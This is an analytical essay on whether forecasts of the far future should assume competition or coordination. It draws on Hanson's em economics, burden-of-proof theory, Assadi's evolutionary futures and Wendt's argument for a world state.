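# Competition or Coordination as the Default Assumption in Models of the Long-Term Future

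## What a baseline regime is and what it means to carry the burden of proof

Models of the long-term future describe what society might look like decades or centuries from now, usually by assuming some technology and working out its consequences. Anyone who builds such a model must also assume either that the main actors (states, firms, perhaps copies of people) keep competing or that some authority or agreement restrains them. Authors often make this choice in passing, though it can affect the result more than anything they assume about the technology.

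The most detailed example is the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which supposes that perhaps within a century people will learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. Hanson calls this model an em, short for emulation. It reproduces the signals of one particular brain closely enough to share that person's skills and mental habits. An em can do a job, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it. The copy starts with all the original's memories and diverges from there. Hanson uses standard economics, physics and sociology to derive dense, hot cities, an economy that doubles every few weeks, and wages not far above the cost of keeping an em running. The wage result deserves the closest look because it depends on more than the technology.

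### How copying drives wages down

Hanson had worked out the mechanism more than twenty years earlier, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). The paper imagines an "upload" (his earlier word for an em) who is a contract lawyer and is indifferent to being copied. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She would plausibly agree if she thought the copy's life worth living, and since the copy can practise law from its first day, that depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above the minimum, the copy can even borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

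Each copy puts one more contract lawyer on the market and lowers the wage slightly. Making another copy is still profitable while the wage is above the lowest she will accept, so the copying continues until the wage falls to that threshold. Other lawyers may find copying repellent and refuse to copy themselves, but a few willing copiers are enough to displace them, even as the total number of lawyers rises. The process also spreads, because copies can borrow to learn trades that no upload has yet practised. The threshold drops too, because lenders do best by seeking out capable people who will work for very little, and those people's copies fill the market. Hanson expected uploads to keep the spending that makes them productive and lose the rest, which would still leave them better off than the poorest they could be.

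In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from before the book came out, Hanson described where the wage for a given job comes to rest. As a formula:

w = h + T/n + p

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies sharing the training cost, and p is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), supposes, as an example, that a year of computing for one em costs $100. If training a lawyer costs $1 million, recovered in a single year, the wage is $200 plus p with ten thousand copies and $101 plus p with a million. In the book, Hanson estimates more loosely that almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once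 a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds exist.

Now suppose an authority licenses ten thousand contract-lawyer ems and enforces that limit, and employers would pay $5,000 a year for the ten-thousandth. The wage is then $5,000, although one more copy would cost only about $200 a year to train and run. With the same scanners, computers and minds, free copying would add lawyers until the wage fell to the cost of a copy. The limit prevents this, so the licensed ems collect the difference.

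Hanson states this condition himself. In 1994 he wrote that willing uploads would keep copying themselves "if not forcibly prevented", and he added in a footnote that there must be too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib, quoted its passage on wages, in which Hanson assumes that ems "have not organized to avoid competing with each other". According to the book's chapter summary, strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the low-wage outcome, though Hanson thinks it would need strong surveillance that is hard to manage. The example above shows the incentive to evade such regulation, since whoever runs a hidden copy makes up to $4,800 a year.

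Hanson's result still depends on the technology, because it requires copying as well as competition. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output, but Caplan points out in the Econlib review that this model has failed for biological humans for centuries. Employers and workers compete today too, but a new worker takes about twenty years to produce, a delay that ems remove. Even competition and copying together don't determine when wages would fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to AGI (artificial general intelligence, software able to do the work people do) and allows that technological progress might keep wages steady or rising for a time, before limits on land and energy make low human wages highly plausible.

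### Regimes and baselines

A model's regime is the assumed state of relations among its main actors. In a competition regime, no authority or agreement can stop an actor from adopting a practice that gives it an advantage. In a coordination regime, something keeps such practices from spreading. This could be a world government, an agreement, or national regulations that converge without a treaty. A model's baseline is the regime assumed when nobody has given a special argument for another one. Hanson's baseline is a competition regime.

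Real worlds mix competition and coordination. Firms may compete for customers under rules that their governments have agreed on, and the licensed lawyers in the example would compete for clients while the cap on their numbers held. Hanson's em world has law, police and property rights, but it is still a competition regime because nothing in it keeps profitable copying from spreading. Since a world could coordinate on copying and compete over nearly everything else, it makes more sense to classify each practice separately than to give a whole civilisation one label.

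For the same reason, the presence of regulation does not show that a coordination regime exists. Hanson told io9 that the most likely regulations in an em economy are those that give a jurisdiction a competitive advantage, such as intellectual property rules that encourage innovation. Such rules spread because of competition, and coordination is evident only where actors give up something that would have benefited them.

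### Three meanings of "default"

A forecaster who calls competition the default may mean that it is the most probable regime, the easiest to analyse, or the most useful to know about before making a decision. In summarising his method, Hanson says he chooses parameter values either because they are most likely or because they are simple enough to support further analysis, and he gives competitive markets with low regulation as his example. In the io9 interview he gave ease of analysis as one reason for assuming low regulation, while granting that many jurisdictions would eventually regulate many things. He also said that people need to know what is likely "if we do nothing" before they decide where to push the future.

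The most probable regime may not be the easiest to analyse or the most useful to study. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 70 percent likely that states will agree to cap em copying and successfully enforce the cap. Coordination is then the most probable regime for em copying, but competition is easier to analyse because the wage can be worked out from supply and demand using a few costs. To model the cap, the forecaster would have to know its size, who gets the licences, and how many hidden copies the inspectors miss. Which regime is most useful to study depends on who is asking. A parliament debating whether to join the agreement needs to know what happens without it, so it should study competition even if that is only 30 percent likely. The agency that will hand out the licences has to study coordination.

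Hanson's description of his target is ambiguous on this point. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he says he seeks what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it". This is a conditional claim, although it reads like one about probability. If parliaments will probably make the effort, then a world in which they make none is improbable, however carefully someone has described it. The phrase also requires a line between special effort and the ordinary running of a society. Legislatures routinely regulate new industries, and two forecasters can agree on every fact but classify that regulation differently. One who counts it as special effort arrives at competition as the baseline, while one who counts it as what governments do anyway arrives at some coordination.

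### Who owes the argument

Disputes about baselines often become disputes about the burden of proof. The side that bears the burden must give reasons first, and loses if it gives none. The other side has the presumption, which means it may wait. Modern discussions usually begin with Archbishop Richard Whately, who in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836) compared a presumption to the possession of ground, which the holder keeps until someone brings a sufficient reason against him. He insisted that it is not "a preponderance of probability". His first example is the criminal trial, where the law presumes the prisoner innocent without implying that innocence is likelier than guilt, or that most people who come to trial are innocent. The burden can therefore fall on someone whose claim is more likely than not. If nine in ten defendants in some court are guilty, a prosecutor's accusation against the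 next one is 90 percent likely to be true before any witness has spoken, but the prosecutor must still prove the case.

A prior probability is how likely a claim is before the evidence under discussion comes in. Unlike a burden of proof, it does not determine who has to find that evidence. In his follow-up review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan objects to Hanson's claim that the em economy would double every month or faster. He argues that the claim starts with a near-zero prior and that Hanson supports it with a couple of flimsy arguments. His complaint is about how much evidence there is. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 therefore needs evidence a thousand times likelier if it is true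 than if it is false just to reach even odds.

Whately also held that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution, since change is not a good in itself and whoever demands it should show cause. This presumption is a poor way to pick a baseline regime. It seems to favour competition, because no world government exists, but national regulators and treaties do exist, and a forecast in which they lose control of a major industry is a forecast of change. Whately adds a presumption against anything contrary to prevailing opinion, which would count against Hanson, and then a counter-presumption against restrictions, which would count against a cap on copying. He considers each restriction an evil in itself until someone proves it necessary. He even lets the presumption differ from person to person, so that an Anglican and a Presbyterian may each start from their own church, and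 an economist and a treaty lawyer could presumably do likewise. The larger problem is that Whately's rule concerns whether people *should* change an institution, while a forecaster wants to know whether they *will*, and bad institutions sometimes last for centuries.

Later philosophers tried to supply the foundations that Whately had left to common sense. Godden and Walton (2007) survey these attempts in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*. Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that rules about the burden of proof need an authority to back them, and that everyday argument has none. The only penalty there for misplacing the burden is that the claim stays untested and the audience unconvinced. In 1977, Nicholas Rescher distinguished the burden on whoever opens a dispute with a thesis from the burden of replying to weighty evidence, which can pass back and forth between the sides.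 Rescher gives the presumption mainly to the most plausible of the rival claims, and so takes account of likelihood, which Whately had excluded.

Douglas Walton's account of presumption fits the practice of modelling best. He treats a presumption as a move in a dialogue, stronger than a supposition and weaker than an assertion. One party puts a claim forward, and the other may reject it at once. If the other party doesn't reject it, both are committed to it for the time being. Anyone who wants to withdraw later must give a good reason, such as new evidence. Otherwise, they must accept the claim long enough for the first party to use it. A reader of *The Age of Em* does much the same by accepting the assumption of low-regulation markets for the length of the book to see what follows. The reader gets a conditional forecast of what happens if that assumption holds, but accepting it provisionally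 is not evidence that it does.

In 2007, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford took the more radical position of doubting whether the burden of proof applies to everyday discussion. A court needs a threshold, such as reasonable doubt, because it has to reach a verdict. People in a discussion often want only to adjust how strongly they believe something, and evidence can help them do that without crossing any threshold. On this probabilistic view, it is hard to see what a burden of proof would require when there is no threshold to meet. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) addresses their doubts and defends a model of everyday burdens that resembles the legal one in structure but differs in some ways.

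Thresholds matter again when someone must act and one mistake would be worse than the other. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury 2008) describes a handyman whose ladder is too short to reach a client's gutters. If the client offers another ladder and says it is safe, the client owes the handyman some proof, because a fall is much worse than a dirty gutter. The same can be true of forecasts. Suppose a finance ministry accepts the 70 percent estimate for a cap on copying. Preparing pensions for a collapse in wages costs 1 unit, and failing to prepare costs 20 if no cap arrives. If q is the probability of the cap, doing nothing has an expected cost of 20(1 − q), which is less than 1 only when q exceeds 0.95. An adviser who tells the ministry to rely on the cap therefore owes it much more evidence, even though the cap is more likely than not.

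*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2013) traces such cases to unequal stakes and separates two duties that the phrase "burden of proof" covers. The first is the duty to *possess* evidence for what one believes. Where truth is the only aim, this duty falls equally on both sides, because whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. The second is the duty to *provide* evidence in a discussion. This can fall unequally even among people who seek only the truth, because nobody has time to argue everything. It makes sense to ask whoever makes a startling claim, or already holds the relevant records, to present evidence first.

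Dare and Kingsbury think philosophers have generalised their idea of the burden of proof from courtrooms and debating societies, where truth is not the main aim. For example, a New Zealand judge dismissed a charge of cannabis possession because the search was unreasonable, even though police had found the drug in the defendant's pocket. Dismissing the charge makes sense as a way to protect rights, but not as a way to find out whether the defendant had cannabis. Dare and Kingsbury argue that in an inquiry that aims at truth, the burden is generally "on all of us alike". They allow exceptions only where an uneven burden helps to bring out the truth, as when tax law makes taxpayers prove their own income.

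Dare and Kingsbury use the stomach ulcer as a cautionary example. In the early 1980s, doctors took it as settled that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting a link to a bacterium, and the Australian Gastroenterology Society turned down Marshall's paper, one of eight it refused out of sixty-seven. The US National Institutes of Health accepted antibiotics as the standard treatment in 1994. In Dare and Kingsbury's view, the profession had treated the acid theory as a default and demanded too much evidence for the rival theory. They concede that the older drugs were safe and worked fairly well, which gave doctors some reason to be cautious about what to prescribe, though not about what to believe.

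On this view, those who assume competition and those who assume coordination must both give evidence. An established theory often seems to have a lighter burden of proof only because its supporters have already presented their evidence. A forecaster who assumes competition can cite the long record of rivalry between states, and a critic can cite agreements that have held. If one record is much stronger, the estimate should change because of that evidence, and assigning the burden of proof to the other side adds no further support.

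## The case for assuming competition

Hanson's simplest reason for assuming competition, which he mentioned to io9, is that it is easy to analyze. This reason would apply even if competition were unlikely. He made a stronger claim in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, calling supply and demand under low regulation "our best way to make predictions". In the *Introduction* and opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, he adds that he expects the actual future to be stranger than his simple baseline.

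Hanson also expects competition to stay strong for a long time. When the podcaster David Wright asked him for immutable laws of social science in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, Hanson was wary of "immutable" but offered competition as a robust feature of all life so far. Organisms competed for billions of years before any of them could form expectations about a rival. Game theory covers only the special case of agents who can foresee each other's plans, so a forecaster can predict something about competitors without knowing how clever they are. Hanson calls competition one of the most robust tools for predicting strange worlds.

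The record of competition is long, but for nearly all of it no creature could make an agreement, so it is weak evidence about creatures who can. Hanson grants some of this. He told Wright that humans have added language, law and governance to the tools that capable agents will keep using, and in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that people already coordinate on an unprecedented scale through markets and governments. But he doubts the reach of this coordination, because the United Nations and global treaties tightly constrain only a few of the ways people compete.

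The book develops this doubt into an argument about what each regime requires. Evolution needs only variation and differential selection to shape outcomes, so it continues unless someone stops it. To stop it, people would have to control almost all reproduction and enforce that control worldwide. Hanson thinks this is far beyond present abilities, and that half-measures may favour whoever is best at evading them. This is a better argument than pointing to how long competition has lasted, because it explains why competition should continue among creatures who can sign treaties. However, it applies to stopping evolution altogether, and capping em copying would be easier, though still hard.

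Hanson also writes about this world because few others will. In the passage on taboos that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he says the book assumes that social systems mostly fail to prevent outcomes many people deplore, such as humans losing the ability to earn wages. His Overcoming Bias post *Problem, No Solution Taboo?* describes the rule he thinks he is breaking. Once people see a change as a problem that politics might solve, they are allowed to discuss failure only to frighten others into trying harder. He told a discussion group that they might consider the em economy a problem and that his analysis could help solve it. Several people still objected, because describing a problem without recommending a solution seemed cold to them.

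If Hanson is right about the taboo, forecasters publish too few scenarios in which regulation fails, and anyone who judges the odds from published scenarios will underestimate the chance of competition. That is a good reason to write such a scenario, but it isn't evidence about how often regulation fails.

In his follow-up review for Econlib (2016), Caplan replies that Hanson's conclusions sound taboo only because he uses words strangely, and that in plain English Hanson predicts a great life for biological humans. This objection supports the competition assumption, because people who expect to retire comfortably on their investments in the em economy have little reason to stop the copying that pays for it. But in the 2012 talk Hanson also said that humans could no longer live on their wages and would depend on property such as land and shares. People without property would have good reason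 to demand a cap on copying, so the politics would depend partly on how many of them there were and whether they could vote.

### From predictable to probable

Hanson's work on space settlement shows most clearly why competition is easy to predict. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who send out "seeds", craft that can each start a colony at an "oasis" such as a star. The colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. If a colony launches N seeds and must launch A for one to survive the journey, it founds G = N/A new colonies.

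Suppose that at the very front of the expansion a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so that G = 2. Some colonists could leave a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still more than replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and the front would now be theirs. The same opportunity exists for as long as G is above 1, so a stable front must move at the highest speed that solves:

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

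Here x is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and T is the time between them. At the solution G = 1, so on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. The derivation does not depend on what the colonists believe or enjoy, and any who prefer a slower life end up behind the front.

The result also depends on Hanson's assumptions that colonists' values vary enough for selection to work, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases. He says these are not the only reasonable assumptions. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adds that Hanson's settlers make short journeys and so go through many generations. If they made a few very long journeys instead, selection would have little time to act, and competition might favour different strategies.

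In his estimates, Hanson doesn't treat competition, the easiest regime to analyse, as the likeliest. His 2008 chapter describes space colonists a million years from now, and he gives at least a 5 percent chance that its assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. Even if those assumptions are badly wrong, he says, the analysis provides a clear baseline for comparing other scenarios. For *The Age of Em*, *Book Review* quotes figures of at least 30 percent given his key assumptions and at least 10 percent without them. These are minimums, so he may privately think the chances are better, but he doesn't claim in any of them that competition is more likely than not.

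One of two good replies on Hanson's behalf is that he is choosing among detailed forecasts, which can fail because either the regime or the details are wrong. The earlier forecaster thinks a cap on em copying is 70 percent likely. If a forecaster using economics gets the details right 80 percent of the time under competition, the competitive forecast has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent chance of being right. Under coordination, the details depend on what the people in charge decide. If a forecaster can guess that only 10 percent of the time, the chance is 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 percent. The 2008 chapter gives an extreme case, in which a central government gives all space colonists the same standard personality. How fast they expand then depends on that personality and can't be predicted from any theory of selection.

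So an author who wants to describe wages, cities and working hours may do best to assume competition, even if they think it is the less likely regime. That justifies the choice of subject, but it is not a reason for readers to expect low wages, because on these figures the cap still has a 70 percent chance of holding.

The other reply is that low regulation need not hold exactly. In the 2012 talk Hanson called falling wages a very robust prediction, which only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop. Ordinary taxes and safety rules would not be enough. If he is right, the forecast fails only in worlds with near-universal control of copying, and the competition assumption is a fair approximation for all the others. This reply is much closer to a claim about probability. It assumes that restricting copying in most places achieves little while copying remains legal in one, which is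 the weakest-link argument and needs its own defence.

The assumption also requires institutions to protect property but fail to limit copying. *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, contains a similar prediction about human wages, and the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17* list its conditions: cheap substitutes for human workers that arrive quickly, low regulation and strong protection of property rights. A state that can protect the owner of a million server racks can presumably find those racks, and perhaps count the ems running on them. Hanson can answer that rival states have a reason to protect property because it attracts investment, while a state that caps copying drives investment away. Competition would then lead states to do the first and not the second. But this answer assumes that states compete for the investment, and they might instead agree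 not to.

### Futures that nobody chose

Hanson's case is mostly about the em economy. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes a broader case that doesn't depend on ems. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The standard is what the dominant actors would have picked before the competition began, had they been able to decide. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen, as does a market that a legislature sets up on purpose. The definition excludes extinction and doesn't require the outcome to be bad.

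Assadi judges whether humanity chose its future from the standpoint of people living before that future arrives. This is important for ems, since Hanson predicts that most of them will love their jobs and be glad to exist. In the 2023 Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says he would expect the inhabitants of almost any future to think it reasonable, because societies work better when their members like the way things are. Their approval therefore doesn't show that anyone earlier chose that future.

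Assadi's historical case is the spread of farming. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger. When growing populations led the two groups to fight over territory, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years almost everyone lived as a farmer. Yet the early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody had decided on it. No Stone Age authority could have stopped farming from spreading, however many people wanted it stopped.

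There is little evidence of what people at the time would have chosen. Assadi admits in the interview that no early farmer left a memoir, and offers the story as a plausible big picture. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson agrees that farmers were sicker and worked harder, but says they had more material comforts, and that a fair share of them were foragers who had switched and interbred with the newcomers. Switching is compatible with Assadi's view, since a band might reasonably take up farming once its neighbours had and still wish that nobody had started. Even so, farming is a single case from a time when global coordination was impossible. It shows that competition can remake the world without anyone's consent, but we cannot infer from it how often that would happen among states that can negotiate.

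People in rich countries see little competitive pressure today. Assadi points out that many governments restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make their economies more competitive. The rich also have few children, a tendency that natural selection should work against. Hanson accepts such facts but calls the present a "dreamtime" of unusually maladaptive behaviour that probably can't last. Assadi gives two reasons why modern experience may lead people to underrate competition.

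One is that people are now far above subsistence. They can afford practices that would once have ruined them. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back down. Hanson illustrates the limit by extending the last century's growth for another million years, which he says would multiply the economy by 10 to the power of 3,000. (With a doubling every 15 years, his own figure for the industrial era, it would be more like 10 to the power of 20,000, which only helps him.)

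The step from slower growth to renewed poverty is less secure because it requires the population to keep growing, and Assadi says in the interview that he is unsure whether the biological human population will. One argument that it will is that groups with high fertility, such as the Amish, will eventually make up most of the population. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, a paper he recommends, disputes this. Digital minds are a stronger case because anyone with the hardware can copy them, so a few enthusiasts could increase the population without much help from everyone else.

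Assadi's other reason is the speed of technological change. Selection takes time to spread an advantageous institution, and lately the conditions that make an institution advantageous haven't lasted long. Suppose 1 percent of the world lives under an institution that lets its users grow 1 percent a year faster than everyone else. If nothing changes, they will be half the world in about 460 years. If new technology removes the advantage after 50 years, they will have reached only about 1.6 percent, and an observer would see no sign of selection. If technological change slowed down for good, later generations might see selection at work.

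Both reasons apply unusually strongly to Hanson's em economy. Copying quickly lowers wages to near subsistence, so few ems can afford an unprofitable way of life. Hanson also expects the economy to grow more through a rising number of ems than through innovation, and most ems run so fast that their world seems more stable to them than ours does to us. Selection would therefore act on a large, poor and rapidly copied population, in conditions that change more slowly by the ems' own clocks. This assumes free copying. For biological humans, the argument from limits concerns a far more distant time, and Hanson says only that we should "weakly expect" the next era to move in that direction.

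### Three ways out, and a lower bound

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. The most obvious is a world government, which could use a monopoly on force to ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. But it might use that power unwisely, or it might not last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that Earth can support life. Assadi mentions the long trend towards larger political units, but counters that no single state has ever ruled the world.

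Strong multilateral coordination could do the same job without a central authority. Assadi gives the small-scale example of Alanya, Turkey, where fishers in the 1970s limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. States find such arrangements harder, partly because no court can hold them to a promise. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some territory. Both could avoid the losses of a war by giving the first country 60 percent of the territory. But that would make the first country stronger, and the second couldn't be sure it wouldn't demand more later.

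Inspection can make promises more credible if each side trusts the inspection. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, which challenges programmers to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, partnered with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament organisation. Contestants wrote software to verify that an object was a real warhead before a state got credit for dismantling it. The winning program passed objects that held very little fissile material. Assadi notes that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows formal proofs of what a program does. A treaty on em copying would face the same problem, and a hidden em would leave fewer traces than a hidden warhead.

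The last condition is a strong defensive advantage, which makes agreement unnecessary. A community that rivals cannot conquer or displace can ignore them and live as it likes, however inefficiently. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands were in roughly this position before ships could reach them, and some of them still live by hunting and gathering. This would still be competition rather than coordination, since nothing stops the neighbours from adopting whatever they please, but communities that fell behind would not be conquered or displaced.

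If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability can't be lower than the probability that they all fail. Write E for an evolutionary future, W for a world government, M for strong multilateral coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage. Then:

P(E) ≥ P(no W) × P(no M, given no W) × P(no D, given no W and no M)

Someone who puts these at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 gets a lower bound of about 29 percent. If the three factors are equal, each must be below about 0.37 to bring the bound under 5 percent. Each safeguard must then have at least roughly a 63 percent chance of appearing even if the ones before it have failed. Assadi recommends no particular numbers. He argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires specific, confident beliefs about the next few thousand years and beyond, which few people have reason to hold.

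The conditions in the formula matter because whatever prevents a world government, such as deep distrust between great powers, would probably make treaties harder too. A forecaster who estimates each safeguard separately and multiplies the results will tend to set the bound too low. Assadi also notes that the figure applies only if humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If there is a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the figure falls from 29 percent to about 24 percent.

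Much depends on the word "inevitable," which Assadi offers as a view one might take. Competition leads to an unchosen outcome only if people didn't want the practices that win, and sometimes they did. Assadi observes that today's world contains many good things and owes much to evolutionary processes, though he doubts that selection always favors what is good.

The size of the penalty matters as well. Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), imagines two civilisations spreading through empty space. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Suppose the two start out equal and the Locusts double their resources 100 times before the empty space runs out. If enjoying life means the Eudaimonians double one time fewer, they finish with half as much as the Locusts, or a third of the total. If they double ten times fewer,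 they finish with about a thousandth as much as the Locusts. In the first case, a large part of the universe goes to people living much as their ancestors hoped. They would still have to defend their third, so this only partly removes the need for Assadi's conditions.

If an evolutionary future has a 50 percent chance when all three safeguards fail, the 29 percent bound falls to about 15 percent. But an evolutionary future is also possible where some safeguard exists, because a world government could collapse or do nothing. If the chance in that case is 10 percent, the total is 0.5 × 0.294 + 0.1 × 0.706, or about 22 percent. This is an estimate rather than a lower bound, but it is still much too high to ignore.

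The estimate is also too low to justify treating competition as the baseline on grounds of probability. The third factor should be left out of this calculation, because a strong defensive advantage removes competitive pressure without creating coordination. The first two factors give 0.6 × 0.7, a 42 percent chance of a competition regime. They would have to average more than about 0.71 for competition to be the more likely regime. Many people would accept such numbers, since they need only think that a world government and a strong alternative to one are each rather unlikely, but those judgements don't come from the formula.

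Applying the result to ems requires a further judgement, because Assadi's conditions concern humanity's ability to restrain competition in general over a very long time, while Hanson's wage forecast depends on a single practice, em copying, in an era that may last only a year or two of calendar time. States too divided to settle their common future might still agree to license copying. Or states might govern nearly everything else but fail to control copying, because it is so profitable and easy to hide.

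## The case for assuming coordination

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that the rivalry between states, which Hanson and Assadi expect to continue, will end in a single world authority. Wendt would welcome that outcome but presents it as a prediction. He guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years, but says his theory does not depend on the figure.

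Wendt, following the sociologist Max Weber, defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. For a world state to exist, countries would have to stop seeing each other as military threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about the use of force. They could keep their own armies, which would enforce those decisions. Wendt thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify as one.

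### From rivalry to a world state

The argument begins with states arming themselves because they can't be sure of each other's intentions and have no higher authority to protect them. A technological lead can win wars, so rivals copy each other's advances, and weapons become more destructive. Wendt, following fellow political scientist Daniel Deudney, argues that more destructive weapons call for security on a larger scale. States could withstand attacks before nuclear weapons existed, but a nuclear attack would shatter them. Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals who can easily kill each other should submit to a common power, and the same reasoning now applies to states.

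Wendt doesn't think weapons are enough to make states give up their sovereignty. An attacker who expects nuclear retaliation will probably hold back, so states may prefer a stand-off, as they did in the Cold War. And even if every state would be safer under a common power, none wants to give up its independence before that power can protect it.

Wendt therefore adds a motive from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, the struggle for recognition. Recognising people means accepting that their standing limits what you may do to them. People want this as individuals and as members of groups, and some will die for it. A ruler can refuse it, but suppressing the demand takes a lot of resources, and Hegel held that a master gains little from the respect of a slave whom he considers worthless. Wendt concludes that unequal recognition is unstable in the long run.

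This instability carries the world through five stages. In the first, states do not recognise one another, and they fight until one conquers the others or they wear each other out and agree to respect each other's sovereignty. In the second, they still fight limited wars, but their citizens grow tired of dying in them, so states learn to settle disputes peacefully. In the third, a peaceful state remains exposed to any neighbour that turns aggressive, which gives states a reason to defend one another. In the fourth, they form a defence pact, but any member can leave and rearm. Only the fifth stage, a world state, can make recognition enforceable.

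Wendt allows for setbacks. If the Axis had won the Second World War, he says, the conquered peoples would have either broken the empire apart or eventually won recognition within it, which would have made it a world state. He sees great powers as the main obstacle to a world state because they are powerful enough to ignore everyone else. He expects ignoring others to become harder as destructive weapons spread to small states and armed groups, and as middle powers federate into new rivals.

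The last stage has the weakest support. Wendt says that recognition nobody can enforce isn't really recognition. He may be right about the concept, but people might still accept an unenforceable promise for centuries if states usually keep it. Great powers that feel threatened by small groups might also choose surveillance and repression over equality.

It is also unclear what evidence would count against the theory. Wendt cites in its favour both the long fall in the number of states and the rise caused by decolonisation, because peoples must win recognition before they can unite on stable terms. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt, a constructivist, leaves too little room for human agency. Constructivists hold that states act on shared ideas that people can change. Wendt anticipated this objection, arguing that people still choose how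 and how quickly the outcome is reached, but this won't satisfy a critic who thinks they can also choose the outcome.

Twelve years later, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015) still put the world state 100 or 200 years away. Wendt also said he needed a further argument for the final step, since peaceful liberal democracies might keep the right to use force without wanting to use it. He makes a moral argument that democracy requires power to answer to the people it affects. Yet Iraqis had no say in the American decision to invade their country. He thinks this contradiction makes a world of sovereign democracies unstable. Such contradictions can last, however, as when the United States declared in 1776 that all men are created equal but kept slavery until 1865.

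Even if Wendt is right, his world state might not restrain em copying. In the talk he says it need only control violence, and could leave taxation, education and culture to individual countries. It could keep the peace among a hundred countries while they competed freely for em businesses. Copying would then still be subject to competition, and wages would fall as Hanson describes.

### Three schools of thought

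Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, expect a world system of governance, which is a broader category than Wendt's world state. Such a system is a set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. It could be a single state or a close union of many. They argue that each of the three main schools of international relations gives reasons to expect such a system.

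Realists hold that states put survival first because no higher authority protects them. After 1945, some realists changed their minds about world government. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to a world empire or to the destruction of civilisation. Deudney prefers to divide control of nuclear weapons among several authorities, all of which must agree before anyone can use them. Jebari and Adler rely on the constructivist Wendt.

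Liberals argue that trade makes war more expensive and creates demand for common rules and a place to settle disputes. Robert Keohane adds that international institutions take a lot of effort to set up but little to maintain, so states tend to keep the ones they have. Francis Fukuyama expects liberal democracy to spread, and democracies rarely fight each other. Jebari and Adler think these processes reinforce one another and could produce a worldwide union resembling the EU.

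The agreement among the three schools would be stronger evidence for their forecast if they had reached it independently, but Wendt borrows his argument about weapons from Deudney. Some members of these schools also disagree with the forecast. The realist John Mearsheimer argues that institutions are tools of powerful states, so other states won't submit to them, and that oceans make distant powers too hard to conquer. Jebari and Adler answer the argument about oceans by listing nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyber warfare. They leave the argument about institutions to the liberals who dispute it, although it is the more serious problem for a system that is supposed to grow peacefully.

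Jebari and Adler's reply to the philosopher David Thorstad is more useful for choosing a baseline. Thorstad doubts that a world government would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, because the United States already has 4.2 percent of the world's people, so a government responsible for everyone would have only about 20 times as much reason to protect humanity. Jebari and Adler answer that the main benefit comes from ending the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous technologies. Something similar may hold for ems. A state that fears a rival will outgrow it has a military reason to allow copying. A secure world government would remove that reason, but not the commercial one.

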